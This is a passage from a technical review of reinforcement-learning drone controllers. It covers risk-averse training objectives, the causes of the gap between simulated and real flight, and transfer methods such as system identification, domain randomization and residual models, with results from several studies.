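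In real flights with wind speeds from the training range, the drone reached its destination in 18 of 20 flights with the limit, and equally often with an earlier distributional method that had no limit. The average accumulated cost was 33 with the limit and 111 without it. A method that limited costs with an ordinary critic had a similar cost of 30 but completed only 14 flights. These results show that the limit reduced violations, but they are a poor measure of crashes, because Wang and Boyle counted a flight as successful even if it included minor collisions, and many short violations can add up to a higher cost than one serious failure.

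Abdin studied, only in simulation, a servicing spacecraft that had 25 days to inspect some of five orbiting targets. Risky inspections were worth more on average, but a failed one brought a large loss. Agents trained to maximise mean return minus variance had returns with about half the variance of those of risk-neutral agents. They also had a lower probability of a mission loss, but a lower average return. Abdin also checked every permitted order of visits to find the highest possible mean for each level of variance. The learned policies came close to this mean and lost missions less often than the plans that achieved it. Plans with the same variance can therefore have different probabilities of failure.

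### Objections and replies

CVaR at 5% depends only on the worst 5% of flights. A buffer of a million transitions holds fewer than seven ten-minute flights, and 5% of that is about a third of one flight. With 200 flights, or 33 hours of flying, the estimate for B depends on the ten worst. On average, about three of these are crashes, but the number varies enough to shift the estimate by about 0.08 in either direction. About 3.5% of 200-flight samples contain no crashes.

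Programmers can reduce this error by oversampling bad conditions, as Frank and colleagues did when estimating the mean. Suppose B crashes only in one kind of gust, which occurs naturally in one flight in 60 but in half of the simulated flights. A sample of 200 flights then contains about 100 crashes. The program weights each flight with the gust by 1/30 and each calm flight by about 2, then selects the worst flights that make up 5% of the total weight. The typical error in the share of crashes falls from about 54% to 7%. As with REASA, this works only if the assumed probability of the gust is right.

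Learning can also be slow at low values of $\alpha$. Methods such as EPOpt discard all but the worst flights, and early in training those may all be failures, which contain little information about how to succeed. One remedy is to start with $\alpha = 1$ and lower it gradually. Distributional critics avoid this waste of data because they train their quantile estimates on transitions from both good and bad flights. But the evidence on whether they learn faster is mixed. Seres and colleagues report that DSAC was about 30% more sample-efficient than SAC, while SAC converged slightly sooner in experiments by Vieira dos Santos and van Kampen.

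A critic with very few quantiles may also be too coarse to represent rare events. Abdin's critic uses fixed levels, the lowest of which is $1/(2K)$ for $K$ quantiles. This level is below the probability of a 1-in-60 event only if $K$ is greater than 30, and below that of a 1-in-6,000 event only if $K$ is greater than 3,000. Critics that draw their levels at random can estimate any quantile, but they seldom train on the extreme ones.

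A controller can be too cautious to reach its goal in time. With $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly a quarter of Liu and colleagues' simulated flights with 12 obstacles ran out of time. The adaptive version addresses this problem with CVaR well, since it collided about as rarely as the most cautious policy and reached the goal more often. Wang and Boyle likewise call worst-case control overly conservative. A limit on the failure probability can also avoid unnecessary caution, because it does not require a controller to be safer than the operator asks.

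The most serious objection is that the worst 5% of simulated flights may not resemble the worst 5% of real ones. As with a crash penalty, training favours B if the simulator produces too few crashes. If B crashes in one in 600 simulated flights, for example, its CVaR is about 0.905. If the simulator never produces the fatal gust, no value of $\alpha$ will make a difference.

Seres and colleagues reply that a risk-averse agent should avoid unfamiliar situations as well as unpredictable ones, so the reason for the critic's uncertainty does not matter. This helps only when the critic predicts a wide spread of returns in unfamiliar states. It seems to have done so near the stall, but quantile training does not guarantee it, and a network can predict a narrow range of good returns for a state it has never encountered.

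When Liu and colleagues placed a U-shaped obstacle in their drone's path, every policy they tried, including the adaptive one, got stuck in the corner. They suspect that such shapes were rare in training and suggest generating more of them. A worst-case objective could include these shapes in its set of models without estimating their probability. Either way, the designers have to know which situations are missing from the simulator.

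## How real flight differs from simulated flight

A simulator can mislead training by leaving out a situation, moving the aircraft wrongly in response to a command, or supplying sensor readings that a real aircraft would not produce.

### Dynamics, sensing and distribution

Earlier formulas used $s$ for both the aircraft's state and the policy's observation. Here $s$ is the true state, including the wind and the battery's charge, and $o$ is the set of readings that the policy receives. Each gap is a difference between two probability distributions:

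$$\text{dynamics gap:}\quad P_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s,a) \neq P_{\text{sim}}(s' \mid s,a)$$
$$\text{sensing gap:}\quad O_{\text{real}}(o \mid s) \neq O_{\text{sim}}(o \mid s)$$
$$\text{distributional gap:}\quad d^\pi_{\text{real}}(s) \neq d^\pi_{\text{sim}}(s)$$

$P$ gives the probability of each next state, $O$ the probability of each set of sensor readings in a given state, and $d^\pi$ the share of flight time that policy $\pi$ spends in each state. There is a dynamics gap if the same motor commands roll the simulated drone at 100 degrees per second and the real one at 90. There is a sensing gap if a real gyroscope reads 3 degrees per second on a drone that is not turning, while the simulated one reads zero. There is a distributional gap if a pilot flies loops with a policy trained on gentle turns, even if the simulator's physics and sensors are perfect.

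A dynamics gap can cause a distributional gap. Coursey, Quinones-Grueiro and Biswas (2024), in *Quantifying the Sim-To-Real Gap in UAV Disturbance Rejection*, trained a policy to counter wind on an octorotor, a drone with eight propellers. The simulated vehicle always faced the same way, but the autopilot on the real one turned it to face the next waypoint. The autopilot is part of the policy's environment, so this was a dynamics gap. It led to a distributional gap because the real vehicle flew at headings that had not occurred in training. Coursey and colleagues found the mismatch by comparing the distribution of each measurement in real and simulated flights.

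The real octorotor strayed about twice as far from its path as the simulated one did on the same five flights. The heading may not be the only cause, because the real vehicle was a different model from the simulated one and ran different autopilot software. The researchers also had to estimate the wind from how fast the real vehicle drifted.

A software detail can also create a distributional gap. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a network to fly a small aeroplane at another drone, which it tracks with a camera in the nose. An early version received the time since the start of the engagement as an input. In training, this time never exceeded the length of an episode. On the aircraft, the program ran continuously while a pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the input grew far beyond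 the training range and the policy behaved unpredictably.

Human pilots need not be a serious source of the gap between simulated and real flight. In *From Novice to Skilled*, Backman, Kulić and Chung (2023) used only simulated pilots to train a policy that corrects a pilot's inputs, then tested it unchanged on a real drone with 29 people. Landing success rose from 17% without the policy to 96% with it, so fairly simple models of pilots were good enough for this task.

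To measure how their quadrotor's simulated motion differs from its real motion, Mysore and colleagues took 160 half-second pieces of flight logs, started the simulated drone in each piece's initial state, and replayed the recorded motor commands. After 3 milliseconds, the real and simulated rotation rates differed by about 3 degrees per second, and the difference kept growing. They consider the difference at 3 milliseconds small enough because their controller takes a new measurement every 1.4 milliseconds, so the simulation needs to be accurate for only about two steps.

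Comparing simulated and real rotation rates after only 3 milliseconds makes the simulator look more accurate than it is. The rates have barely begun to change by then, so an error in the simulated delay hardly shows, but it can still destabilise the drone over the next fifth of a second. In a more informative test, Mysore and colleagues replayed the pilot's commands and let the policy fly the simulated drone. The simulated rates differed from those of the real flight by 6.5 degrees per second on average, with a standard deviation of 6.1. The error spiked during aggressive manoeuvres, so the simulator was least accurate in the kind of flight that contributes least to the average.

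### Control delay and motor lag

Sensors, filters, computers and radio links all take time, so a command always responds to a slightly earlier state. For an oscillation of frequency $f$, a delay of $T$ seconds shifts the response by

$$\varphi = 360^\circ \times f\,T.$$

An oscillation at 5 Hz repeats every 200 milliseconds. A delay of 20 milliseconds is a tenth of that cycle, or 36 degrees.

To stop an oscillation, a controller has to twist the drone against its rotation. Suppose the rotation rate is proportional to $\sin\theta$ and the controller opposes the rate with strength $k$, but uses the rate from 20 milliseconds ago. Its twist is then

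$$-k\sin(\theta - 36^\circ) \approx -0.81\,k\sin\theta + 0.59\,k\cos\theta.$$

The first term opposes the rotation with 81% of the intended strength. The second removes no energy over a full cycle. At 12.5 Hz, the same delay causes a phase lag of 90 degrees, which leaves no damping. At 25 Hz the lag is 180 degrees, so the controller pushes in the direction of the rotation and amplifies the oscillation. The risk is greatest for a policy that reacts strongly to small errors, because it pushes hardest.

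In the running example, the 20-millisecond delay lasts five control steps. A policy trained in a simulator without delay acts as if each command takes effect at once. On the real drone, it sends several more commands before the first has any effect, and since the error persists, it keeps correcting and overshoots. Retraining with the delay does not fully solve this if the inputs stay the same, because the next state depends on the last five motor commands and the 13 inputs include only the most recent one.

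A low data rate has a similar effect. In early flights by van Hamersveld and colleagues, the policy received telemetry 10 to 20 times a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50 updates a second. At 10 updates a second, a reading is on average 50 milliseconds old when the policy uses it, compared with 10 milliseconds at 50 updates a second. The extra 40 milliseconds adds about 29 degrees of phase lag to an oscillation at 2 Hz. They describe matching the training and flight rates as a key insight.

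Motors add a lag of their own, because a propeller takes time to change speed. A common model is

$$\dot n = \frac{n_{\text{cmd}} - n}{\tau_m},$$

where $n$ is the motor's speed, $n_{\text{cmd}}$ the commanded speed and $\tau_m$ the time constant. With $\tau_m = 20$ milliseconds, the motor follows a 5 Hz command about 32 degrees late and with 85% of its size. Together with the 20-millisecond delay, this leaves about a third of the intended damping.

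Real motors are more complicated than simple motor models. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) models motors with different time constants for speeding up and slowing down, limits how fast their speed can change, and delays each command by one step. For their aeroplane, van Hamersveld and colleagues assumed response times of 0.05 seconds for the control surfaces and 0.4 seconds for the throttle.

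### Battery, mass and air

As a battery drains, its voltage falls and the motors turn more slowly at the same command. Thrust grows roughly with the square of motor speed, so if a 10% drop in voltage reduces the speed by 10%, thrust falls by 19%. A drone that hovered at a 34% thrust command then needs about 42%, and the same difference in command between motors produces 19% less torque. A PID controller compensates because it accumulates any error that persists. A network without memory does so only if it has learned to compute each command by adjusting the previous one.

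Errors in mass and inertia also change how strongly the drone responds. A 10% higher moment of inertia means 9% less angular acceleration from the same torque, and a heavier drone sinks at a thrust that should keep it at a constant height. The direction of the error can matter more than its size. In *ASTER*, Cao, Zhou and Li (2026) trained a policy to fly a quadrotor upside down through waypoints with a payload hanging from a cable. They varied the cable's length and the payload's mass by up to 20% in training and by up to 40% in simulated tests, with 200 random tracks for each setting.

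| Change from the nominal value | Success with changed payload mass | Success with changed cable length |
|---|---|---|
| −40% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| −20% | 93% | 97% |
| None | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| +20% | 91.5% | 82.5% |
| +40% | 82% | 56% |

A cable 40% shorter than expected had little effect, but one 40% longer made nearly half the flights fail. Cao and colleagues explain that a payload on a longer cable is harder to swing around and more likely to get caught in the propellers.

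Drag grows with speed, so a simulator that ignores it can be accurate in a hover and wrong in fast flight. A policy trained in that simulator brakes too early, since the air also slows the real drone. On a fixed-wing aircraft, forces from the air dominate and are difficult to measure. Van Hamersveld and colleagues estimated how steeply lift rises with the angle of the airflow and got 1.3 from one flight but about 3 from two others, in which a wind vane measured the angle. Their estimate of the rudder's side force changed sign between flights.

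A policy can sometimes tolerate much larger errors. After their flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues discovered that the training simulator had mixed up two coordinate frames, which made turning in simulation about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had still intercepted targets in real flight. An aircraft that turns more easily than expected is probably easier to control than one that responds late.

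A rotor gains lift near the ground because the air beneath it cannot escape freely. By the standard formula for a single rotor, the gain at constant power is about 7% at a height of one rotor radius and 33% at half a radius. A drone whose policy was not trained with this ground effect may float or bounce when landing. Downwash, the column of air that a drone pushes down, causes a second drone that flies into it to lose lift and drop. The same can happen to a drone that descends quickly into its own wake. Ground effect and downwash are both brief, so they add little to average tracking error, but they occur where a drone has little room to recover.

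### Vibration and drifting position estimates

Motors and propellers shake the airframe, and the gyroscope measures the shaking along with the drone's rotation. If a policy changes a motor command by 0.01 for every degree per second of error, noise of 5 degrees per second shifts the command by 0.05 at every step. These shifts make the motor speeds uneven, which shakes the airframe more and adds to the noise. Filtering the gyroscope signal reduces the noise but delays the signal. For example, averaging the last 20 milliseconds of readings adds a delay of 10 milliseconds, which is a phase lag of 18 degrees at 5 Hz.

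A real flight can also fail because the drone's position estimate drifts. Without satellite positioning or external cameras, a drone has to work out its position by adding up its estimated velocities over time. A constant velocity error of 0.1 metres per second makes the position estimate wrong by a metre after 10 seconds. The policy then steers the drone to the wrong place, even if it follows the estimated position accurately, and a better model of the motors cannot correct this.

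Zhao and colleagues measured such an effect with a quadrotor that can reverse its propellers. The drone starts on the ground in any orientation, including upside down, and has to reach a stable hover above the same spot. Besides its motion sensors, it has only a distance sensor and an optical-flow camera, which measures how fast the image of the ground moves. The camera gives no valid reading when the drone is upside down or moves too fast. The policy therefore uses a recurrent network, which has a memory, to infer the drone's displacement from past readings.

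| | Simulation | Real flight |
|---|---|---|
| Largest horizontal drift | 0.35 m | 0.53 m |
| Time to a stable hover | 1.26 s | 1.29 s |
| Change in commands (lower is smoother) | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Zhao and colleagues blame the extra drift mainly on the optical-flow sensor. The other two rows support this explanation, since a wrong motor model would probably have changed the recovery time too. But the team did not give the policy better flow readings, which would have tested the explanation directly.

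In real flight, the quadrotor recovered in all ten undisturbed trials, eight of ten in wind, and eight of ten with added weight. These figures are not comparable with the 95% success rate in simulation, because a simulated recovery had to end within half a metre of the target horizontally, while a real one only had to avoid a crash.

### Why policies learn to oscillate

If a controller runs at 250 steps a second and switches its motor command between high and low at each step, the command oscillates at 125 Hz. A simulated motor with a time constant of 20 milliseconds follows only about 6% of that swing, and the drone's inertia smooths out most of what remains. The rotation rates barely change, so the tracking score barely changes either. Most simulated motors also don't overheat, wear out or shake the gyroscope.

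Training in a simulator with exact sensors rewards strong reactions to tiny errors, because they remove each error a little sooner. On a real drone, the same reactions turn sensor noise into rapid motor commands.

Neuroflight, an earlier framework by members of the same research group as Mysore and colleagues, is an early example. Its reward penalised changes in the motor commands by up to 100 points per step, but it also gave up to 1,000 points for using little power while the error was small and deducted 10 million points for a command just 1% above the maximum. The agents flew smoothly in simulation, but only one out of dozens was controllable on the real drone, and the researchers had to find it through trial flights. Even that agent's motor commands oscillated strongly at around 330 Hz, and later tests with it had to be short because the motors overheated.

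Mysore and colleagues called their replacement RE+AL. Besides the new reward and the extra inputs, they changed the commands used in training. Neuroflight's training commands had jumped from zero to a random rotation rate, held it for a few seconds and returned to zero. RE+AL used random commands that change continuously, as a pilot's do, so its training commands were closer to those in real flight. Training time fell from nearly 9 hours to under 50 minutes, and every agent could fly the real drone. The strongest rapid oscillation was much smaller, and its frequency fell to about 130 Hz.

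| Controller | Tracking error in simulation | Tracking error in flight | Current in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned PID | 11.4°/s | 5.0°/s | 8.1 A |
| Best Neuroflight agent | 7.3°/s | 5.2°/s | 22.9 A |
| RE+AL agents | 6.8 ± 2.1°/s | 4.2 ± 1.1°/s | 5.9 ± 3.1 A |

Mysore and colleagues report that RE+AL outperforms a well-tuned PID controller, but its lead in both tracking and current is smaller than one standard deviation. They tuned the PID controller with the standard Ziegler-Nichols method, which an expert can often improve on. The results are therefore better evidence that RE+AL matched a conventional controller than that it beat one. RE+AL's improvement in reliability over Neuroflight is much clearer.

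With some agents, a large yaw command occasionally disturbed roll or pitch. Agents that trained for longer than about a million steps tracked better in simulation but often flew worse on the real drone, with noisier motor commands.

A later method from the group, CAPS (conditioning for action policy smoothness), adds two penalties to the policy's training objective:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}}(\theta) = J(\theta) - \lambda_T\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_\theta(s_{t+1})\big\| - \lambda_S\, \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\pi_\theta(s_t) - \pi_\theta(\tilde s_t)\big\|.$$

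$s$ again stands for the policy's inputs, and $\tilde s_t$ is a copy of $s_t$ with a little random noise. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of the penalties. The first penalty discourages large changes in the commands from one step to the next, and the second discourages different commands for almost identical inputs. For example, if noise of 5 degrees per second shifts a motor command by 0.05, the second penalty trains the policy to react less, even if the simulated gyroscope has no noise.

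A smoothness term in the reward affects the policy only through estimates of future reward. The CAPS penalties depend directly on the network's outputs, so the program can compute exactly how each network weight affects them. But a policy trained with strong penalties may also react slowly to a violent gust or a failed motor, which require abrupt commands. Because such events are rare, slow reactions to them may reduce the average reward too little to counteract the penalties.

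Some oscillations have causes other than the gap between simulation and reality. The policy of van Hamersveld and colleagues swung its rudder back and forth in both simulation and flight, despite a penalty on command changes. The swings grew with the estimated distance to the target, even when the researchers supplied false distances. The researchers ruled out several explanations but did not find the cause. Replacing the policy's rudder commands with those of a conventional damper did not significantly reduce the interception rate.

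### What the policy commands

The choice of action determines which of these errors the policy has to handle itself.

| Policy's output | Left to conventional controllers | Errors that affect the policy most |
|---|---|---|
| Motor commands | Nothing | Motor lag, battery voltage, inertia, vibration |
| Total thrust and rotation rates | Reaching the commanded rates | Mass, drag, loss of thrust |
| Velocities | Tilt, thrust and rotation rates | Slow response, unexpected autopilot behaviour |

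Policies that command thrust and rotation rates performed best in tests by Kaufmann and colleagues. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, such policies succeeded in 95% of recoveries, compared with 69% for policies that command motor speeds directly. RE+AL shows that direct motor control can still work well on real drones.

The inner controller matters too. Zhao and colleagues used incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI), which corrects the twist on the drone according to its measured angular acceleration:

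$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{now}} + K\,(\dot\Omega_{\text{wanted}} - \dot\Omega_{\text{measured}}).$$

$M_{\text{now}}$ is the current twist estimated from the motor speeds, $\dot\Omega$ is angular acceleration, and $K$ is a constant. If a gust or an off-centre weight makes the drone turn too slowly, the difference in brackets becomes positive and the controller adds twist without having to identify the cause.

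Replacing INDI with a simpler proportional controller raised average drift from 0.35 to 0.43 metres in simulation, but from 0.53 to 1.12 metres on the real drone. With added weight, the number of successful recoveries fell from eight in ten to four in ten, although with so few trials the difference could be due to chance. The simulation therefore seems to have greatly underestimated the value of INDI.

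An inner controller helps only if the simulator reproduces it. Zhao and colleagues used the same inner controller in simulation and on the drone, but Coursey and colleagues did not, which caused the difference in heading. Their policy could change the autopilot's target velocity by at most 1 metre per second on each horizontal axis, once every half second. These limits reduce the harm a bad command can do, but they also prevent the policy from responding to a short gust.

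### Separating control errors from perception errors

A policy may fail in flight because it controls the aircraft poorly or because it receives poor information. Cao and colleagues tracked their quadrotor and its payload with external motion-capture cameras, which largely ruled out poor information as a cause.

| Manoeuvre | Time in simulation | Time in flight | Top speed in simulation | Top speed in flight |
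|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single loop | 0.98 s | 1.34 s | 3.83 m/s | 4.01 m/s |
| Double loop | 2.87 s | 3.14 s | 7.05 m/s | 6.63 m/s |

The top speeds in real and simulated flight agree within 6%, but the single loop took 37% longer in real flight. Cao and colleagues call the differences in time slight and note that they shrink in the longer manoeuvre. In seconds, though, the delay was about the same in both manoeuvres (0.36 and 0.27). A difference at the start of the manoeuvre could explain this better than an error that builds up during it.

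van Hamersveld and colleagues could not rely on such cameras, because their aeroplane flew outdoors. At first they could not tell whether failed interceptions came from the controller or from the vision system. They then replaced the real target with a virtual one. From the aeroplane's position and attitude, a program computed where a target at chosen coordinates would appear in the camera image, and passed the result to the same tracking filter as before. A failure could no longer be due to a missed detection.

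Onboard video showed the aeroplane passing through a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts. With a moving virtual target, it came within the required 3 metres in four of eight attempts, missed by 5.6 and 7.3 metres in two, and turned away in the other two. In the last two, the filter had probably produced an implausible distance that had not occurred in the policy's training. In simulation, the policy's success rate ranged from 47% to 83% depending on the direction of approach, so eight attempts are too few to show that the policy did worse in flight.

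Van Hamersveld and colleagues counted three successes in six attempts against a real aeroplane. The pilots took over each time to prevent a collision. The target's flight log was corrupted, so the distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres are estimates from video frames. None of these estimates meets the 3-metre criterion, although the aeroplane probably came closer after the last two frames.

In one failure, the vision system mistook a bird or another aircraft for the target. The simulator had included missed detections but no false ones, and the policy had learned in training to keep going when it lost sight of a target. Six seconds into the pursuit, the policy had received no detection for 3.7 seconds and was still flying steadily towards the filter's estimate.

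## Training in simulation for transfer to hardware

Zero-shot transfer means flying a real aircraft with a policy trained only in simulation. Engineers prepare for it by measuring the aircraft and matching the simulator to it, by training on many simulated aircraft with different properties, or by learning the simulator's errors from flight data. Many projects combine these methods.

### System identification

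System identification means measuring an aircraft and setting the simulator accordingly. Sun and colleagues did this for two quadrotors in five steps:

1. They measured each drone's mass and the length of its arms.
2. They calculated its moment of inertia from a computer model with the same materials and weight distribution, to within about 10%.
3. They put a motor and propeller on a test stand, raised the throttle from 0 to 100% in fixed increments, and fitted a quadratic formula that gives the thrust at each motor speed.
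4. They switched the throttle between 5% and 95% and obtained a motor time constant of 35 milliseconds from the response.
5. They commanded a sudden change in rotation rate on the real drone and the simulated one, then adjusted the simulator's delay and PID constants until the two responses matched.

The delay was about 90 milliseconds when a computer on the ground ran the policy and under 30 milliseconds when an onboard computer ran it. After completing all five steps, Sun and colleagues saw no need to randomize the drone's physical parameters, but they still varied the starting positions and, depending on the task, the gates and obstacles.

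### Domain randomization

Domain randomization trains one policy on many simulated vehicles. Let $\xi$ stand for a vehicle's physical parameters, such as its mass, inertia, thrust and motor lag, and let $J(\pi, \xi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ on that vehicle. Engineers choose a distribution $p(\xi)$, and training searches for

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right].$$

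The program draws a new $\xi$ at the start of each simulated flight and keeps it until the flight ends. With a range of ±20% around a mass of 1 kilogram, for example, one flight might use 0.85 kilograms and the next 1.1. The policy usually does not receive $\xi$, so it has to fly acceptably whatever the vehicle's parameters are. The objective is the expected performance that Paul and colleagues defined, with the vehicle's parameters as the environment variables.

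### Residual models

A residual model corrects the simulator instead of varying it. Engineers fly the real aircraft and record each state $s$, action $a$ and next state $s'$. They then start the simulator in each recorded state, apply the recorded action and compare its prediction, $f(s,a)$, with what happened. The difference is the residual. A small learned model $g_\psi$ predicts this residual from the state and action, and training minimises

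$$L(\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| s'_i - f(s_i,a_i) - g_\psi(s_i,a_i) \right\|^2.$$

From then on, the simulator outputs $f(s,a) + g_\psi(s,a)$ at each step, and the policy trains in this corrected simulator. For example, a simulator without air resistance predicts that a coasting drone will keep its speed. If the drone slows down in the flight log, the residual model $g_\psi$ adds the missing deceleration.

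Like a critic's loss, this loss is an average over records, so the correction is unreliable in situations that the flight log seldom contains, such as steep descents. Rao and colleagues add that residual learning depends strongly on how good the original simulator is.

The best-known example is the Swift racing drone. *Champion-level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how its developers used real flights to model the simulator's errors in motion and position estimates, then continued training in the corrected simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. *One Net to Rule Them All* (Ferede, Blaha et al., 2025) points out that such controllers rely on a precise model of one drone and transfer poorly to others.

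### The five factors of SimpleFlight

In late 2024, Chen and colleagues tested which of these measures help on a real drone. Their training method, SimpleFlight, uses PPO to train a policy that follows arbitrary paths. It has five main features:

1. The policy's inputs include the drone's velocity, and they describe its orientation by a rotation matrix (nine numbers) instead of a quaternion (four). Using a quaternion made performance in simulation about 64% worse.
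2. The critic receives the time since the start of the flight, but the policy does not. When the policy received it too, its simulated error over ten laps rose from 0.6 to 1.0 centimetres, because the laps lasted longer than any training flight. The aeroplane of van Hamersveld and colleagues had the same problem.
3. The reward penalises changes between successive commands.
4. Engineers measure the drone's parameters and randomize only those that affect flight strongly and are hard to measure.
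5. Each update uses a large batch of simulated flights. Larger batches kept improving real flights after performance in simulation had levelled off.

Most of the real flights used a Crazyflie tracked by motion-capture cameras. The main test was a figure-eight with 5.5-second laps and a top speed of 1.6 metres per second. It was flown three times, for ten laps each time. The error is the average horizontal distance from the intended position.

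With the penalty on changes in the commands, the error was 2.8 centimetres on normal laps and 5.1 centimetres on faster laps of 3.5 seconds. Penalising the size of the commands instead gave errors of 6.6 and 11.0 centimetres. Penalising jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, gave 4.7 centimetres on the normal laps, but the drone did not complete the fast ones. A low-pass filter on the commands failed at every speed. Some fast flights failed when the penalty's weight was too low, and tracking got worse when it was too high.

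To test randomization, Chen and colleagues changed one parameter at a time in the simulator, either randomizing it around the measured value or setting it 30% too high. With measured values and no randomization, the error in real flight was 2.8 cm. The errors for the other settings follow, also in centimetres.

| Parameter | Measured, ±10% | Measured, ±30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, ±30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
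| Mass | 4.1 | 6.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Inertia | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor time constant | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Randomizing a well-measured parameter always increased the error. Even a 30% mistake in the motor time constant did less harm than randomizing it by ±10% around the right value. Thrust was the exception, because randomization almost completely made up for a wrong value. It did not for mass, even though the range around the wrong mass included the true one. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend measuring mass and inertia, which is easy, and randomizing the thrust coefficient if engineers cannot calibrate it accurately.

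The large differences in the table support this advice better than the small ones. For each setting, the team flew one policy, picked at random from three training runs, so a gap of half a centimetre may come from the training run rather than the setting. The error also excludes altitude, which a wrong mass or thrust affects most directly.

SimpleFlight's average error was less than half that of two earlier learned controllers on every path tested. On the normal figure-eight, one of them had an error of 18.1 centimetres, and the other, DATT, failed. The paper counts four failures and four successes in DATT's ten flights on a zigzag path, and does not explain the other two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may not be entirely fair, since the controllers differ in their simulators, inputs and outputs. SimpleFlight also did slightly better on most paths than a carefully tuned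 conventional controller on a larger quadrotor.

### Averaging over vehicles

Domain randomization maximises an average over vehicles, so it can favour a policy that crashes some of them. Suppose a fast policy earns 95 on 95% of the simulated vehicles and crashes the other 5% for a return of 0, while a cautious policy earns 88 on every vehicle. The fast policy's average is

$$0.95 \times 95 + 0.05 \times 0 = 90.25,$$

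which is higher than 88. It would stay ahead as long as it crashed fewer than 7.4% of the vehicles. More training data would not help, because one vehicle in 20 is already common in training.

As in the earlier example of weak motors, the fast policy's average of 90.25 does not describe any single real drone, which either earns 95 on every flight or crashes on every flight. The ranking also depends on the range that the engineers choose. If they widen it until 10% of the vehicles crash, the fast policy's average drops to 85.5 and it loses, although the real drone has not changed.

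In simulations by Ferede and colleagues, a network with a higher average reward crashed more often. They trained networks to race a quadrotor with 5-inch propellers through seven gates and tested each on 1,000 simulated flights. A network trained without randomization had an average reward of 99.4 and crashed in 2.0% of flights, while one trained with ±30% randomization had an average reward of 74.0 and crashed in 0.1%. Randomization reduced crashes here, but selecting by average reward would mean choosing the network trained without it.

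EPOpt addresses the averaging problem by training only on the flights with the lowest returns. For example, the program might fly the current policy once on each of 100 simulated vehicles and keep the worst ten flights. For the fast policy above, these would be five crashes and five flights with a return of 95. Their average return is 47.5, so the cautious policy scores much higher.

This objective is the conditional value at risk, so the fast policy would again score higher if it crashed fewer than 0.74% of the vehicles. EPOpt also makes the choice of range more important, because drones too weak to hover could fill the worst tenth in every round, and the policy would learn little from them.

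### One network for two racing drones

Ferede and colleagues also flew their networks on two real racing quadrotors, with 3-inch and 5-inch propellers. The smaller drone has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the larger one. For each drone, they measured the parameters in manual flights and trained four specialist networks, one without randomization and three with the parameters randomized by ±10%, ±20% and ±30%. They also trained a general network on parameter ranges wide enough to include both drones. Each network made three real flights of 12 seconds, the first with a full battery and the last with a nearly empty one.

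| Network | Gates passed, 3-inch | Gates passed, 5-inch | Simulated crashes, 3-inch | Simulated crashes, 5-inch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 5–7 | 8–13 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| ±10% | 38–39 | 46–47 | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| ±20% | 35–36 | 48–49 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ±30% | 37 | 41–42 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| General | 31 | 46 | 5.4% | 1.2% |

Without randomization the networks had passed 46 to 60 gates in simulation, so nearly all of their skill disappeared in real flight. A little randomization restored it, and more made the drones slower. The general network was clearly worse than the specialists on the 3-inch drone, and it crashed more often than any of them in the 3-inch simulation. On the 5-inch drone it passed as many gates as the ±10% specialist, though it earned less reward. But the specialists crashed in at least 99.8% of simulated flights on the drone they weren't trained for.

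Ferede and colleagues tried to help the general network identify its vehicle by adding past states, past actions or even the true physical parameters to its inputs. They were surprised that none of these additions clearly improved the network. Since even the true parameters did not help, the difficulty probably lay in training rather than missing information. They suggest that longer training or different settings might help.

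### RAPTOR

*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) succeeded with a policy that identifies its vehicle in flight. The paper argues that ordinary domain randomization makes policies too cautious. A policy without memory receives the same inputs from a weak drone and a strong one, so in a state that is dangerous only for the weak drone, it has to take the action that saves the weak drone even when it is flying the strong one. The fast policy does the opposite, in that it fails on a minority of vehicles but does better on the rest. Which of the two happens depends on how common the weak vehicles are and how heavily crashes are penalized.

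A policy that recognised its vehicle could avoid both. In the earlier example, it could earn 95 on most vehicles and 88 on the difficult ones, an average of 94.65. RAPTOR trains such a policy in three steps:

1. The program draws 1,000 simulated quadrotors from a very wide range of physical parameters.
2. It trains a separate policy, or teacher, for each quadrotor with SAC. A teacher has to fly only one vehicle, so it does not have to compromise.
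3. It trains a single student network to reproduce each teacher's motor commands on that teacher's quadrotor. The student does not receive the physical parameters, but it has a memory, so it can infer them from how the drone responds to its commands.

The teachers' reward includes a penalty of 100 for leaving a permitted range of positions and speeds, while an ordinary step earns at most 1.5. The student has only 2,084 parameters and runs on the smallest flight computers. Eschmann and colleagues checked that the student identifies the vehicle by trying to predict each simulated drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the student's memory. A linear formula accounted for 95% of the variation.

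The same network controlled ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Each drone flew five consecutive laps of a figure-eight. At 10 seconds per lap, the root-mean-square error ranged from 7 to 19 centimetres, with a mean of 11. At 5.5 seconds per lap, it ranged from 17 to 29 centimetres, with a mean of 20. On the Crazyflie, the error was 19 centimetres, compared with 17 for an earlier policy trained specifically for that drone.

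SimpleFlight's error of 2.8 centimetres on a Crazyflie with the same lap time is far lower than RAPTOR's, although the two teams measured error differently. RAPTOR's larger error is probably not mainly due to using one policy for many vehicles. SimpleFlight's policy receives the next half second of the path as an input, while RAPTOR's receives no preview, and Eschmann and colleagues suspect that the missing preview limits RAPTOR's tracking most.

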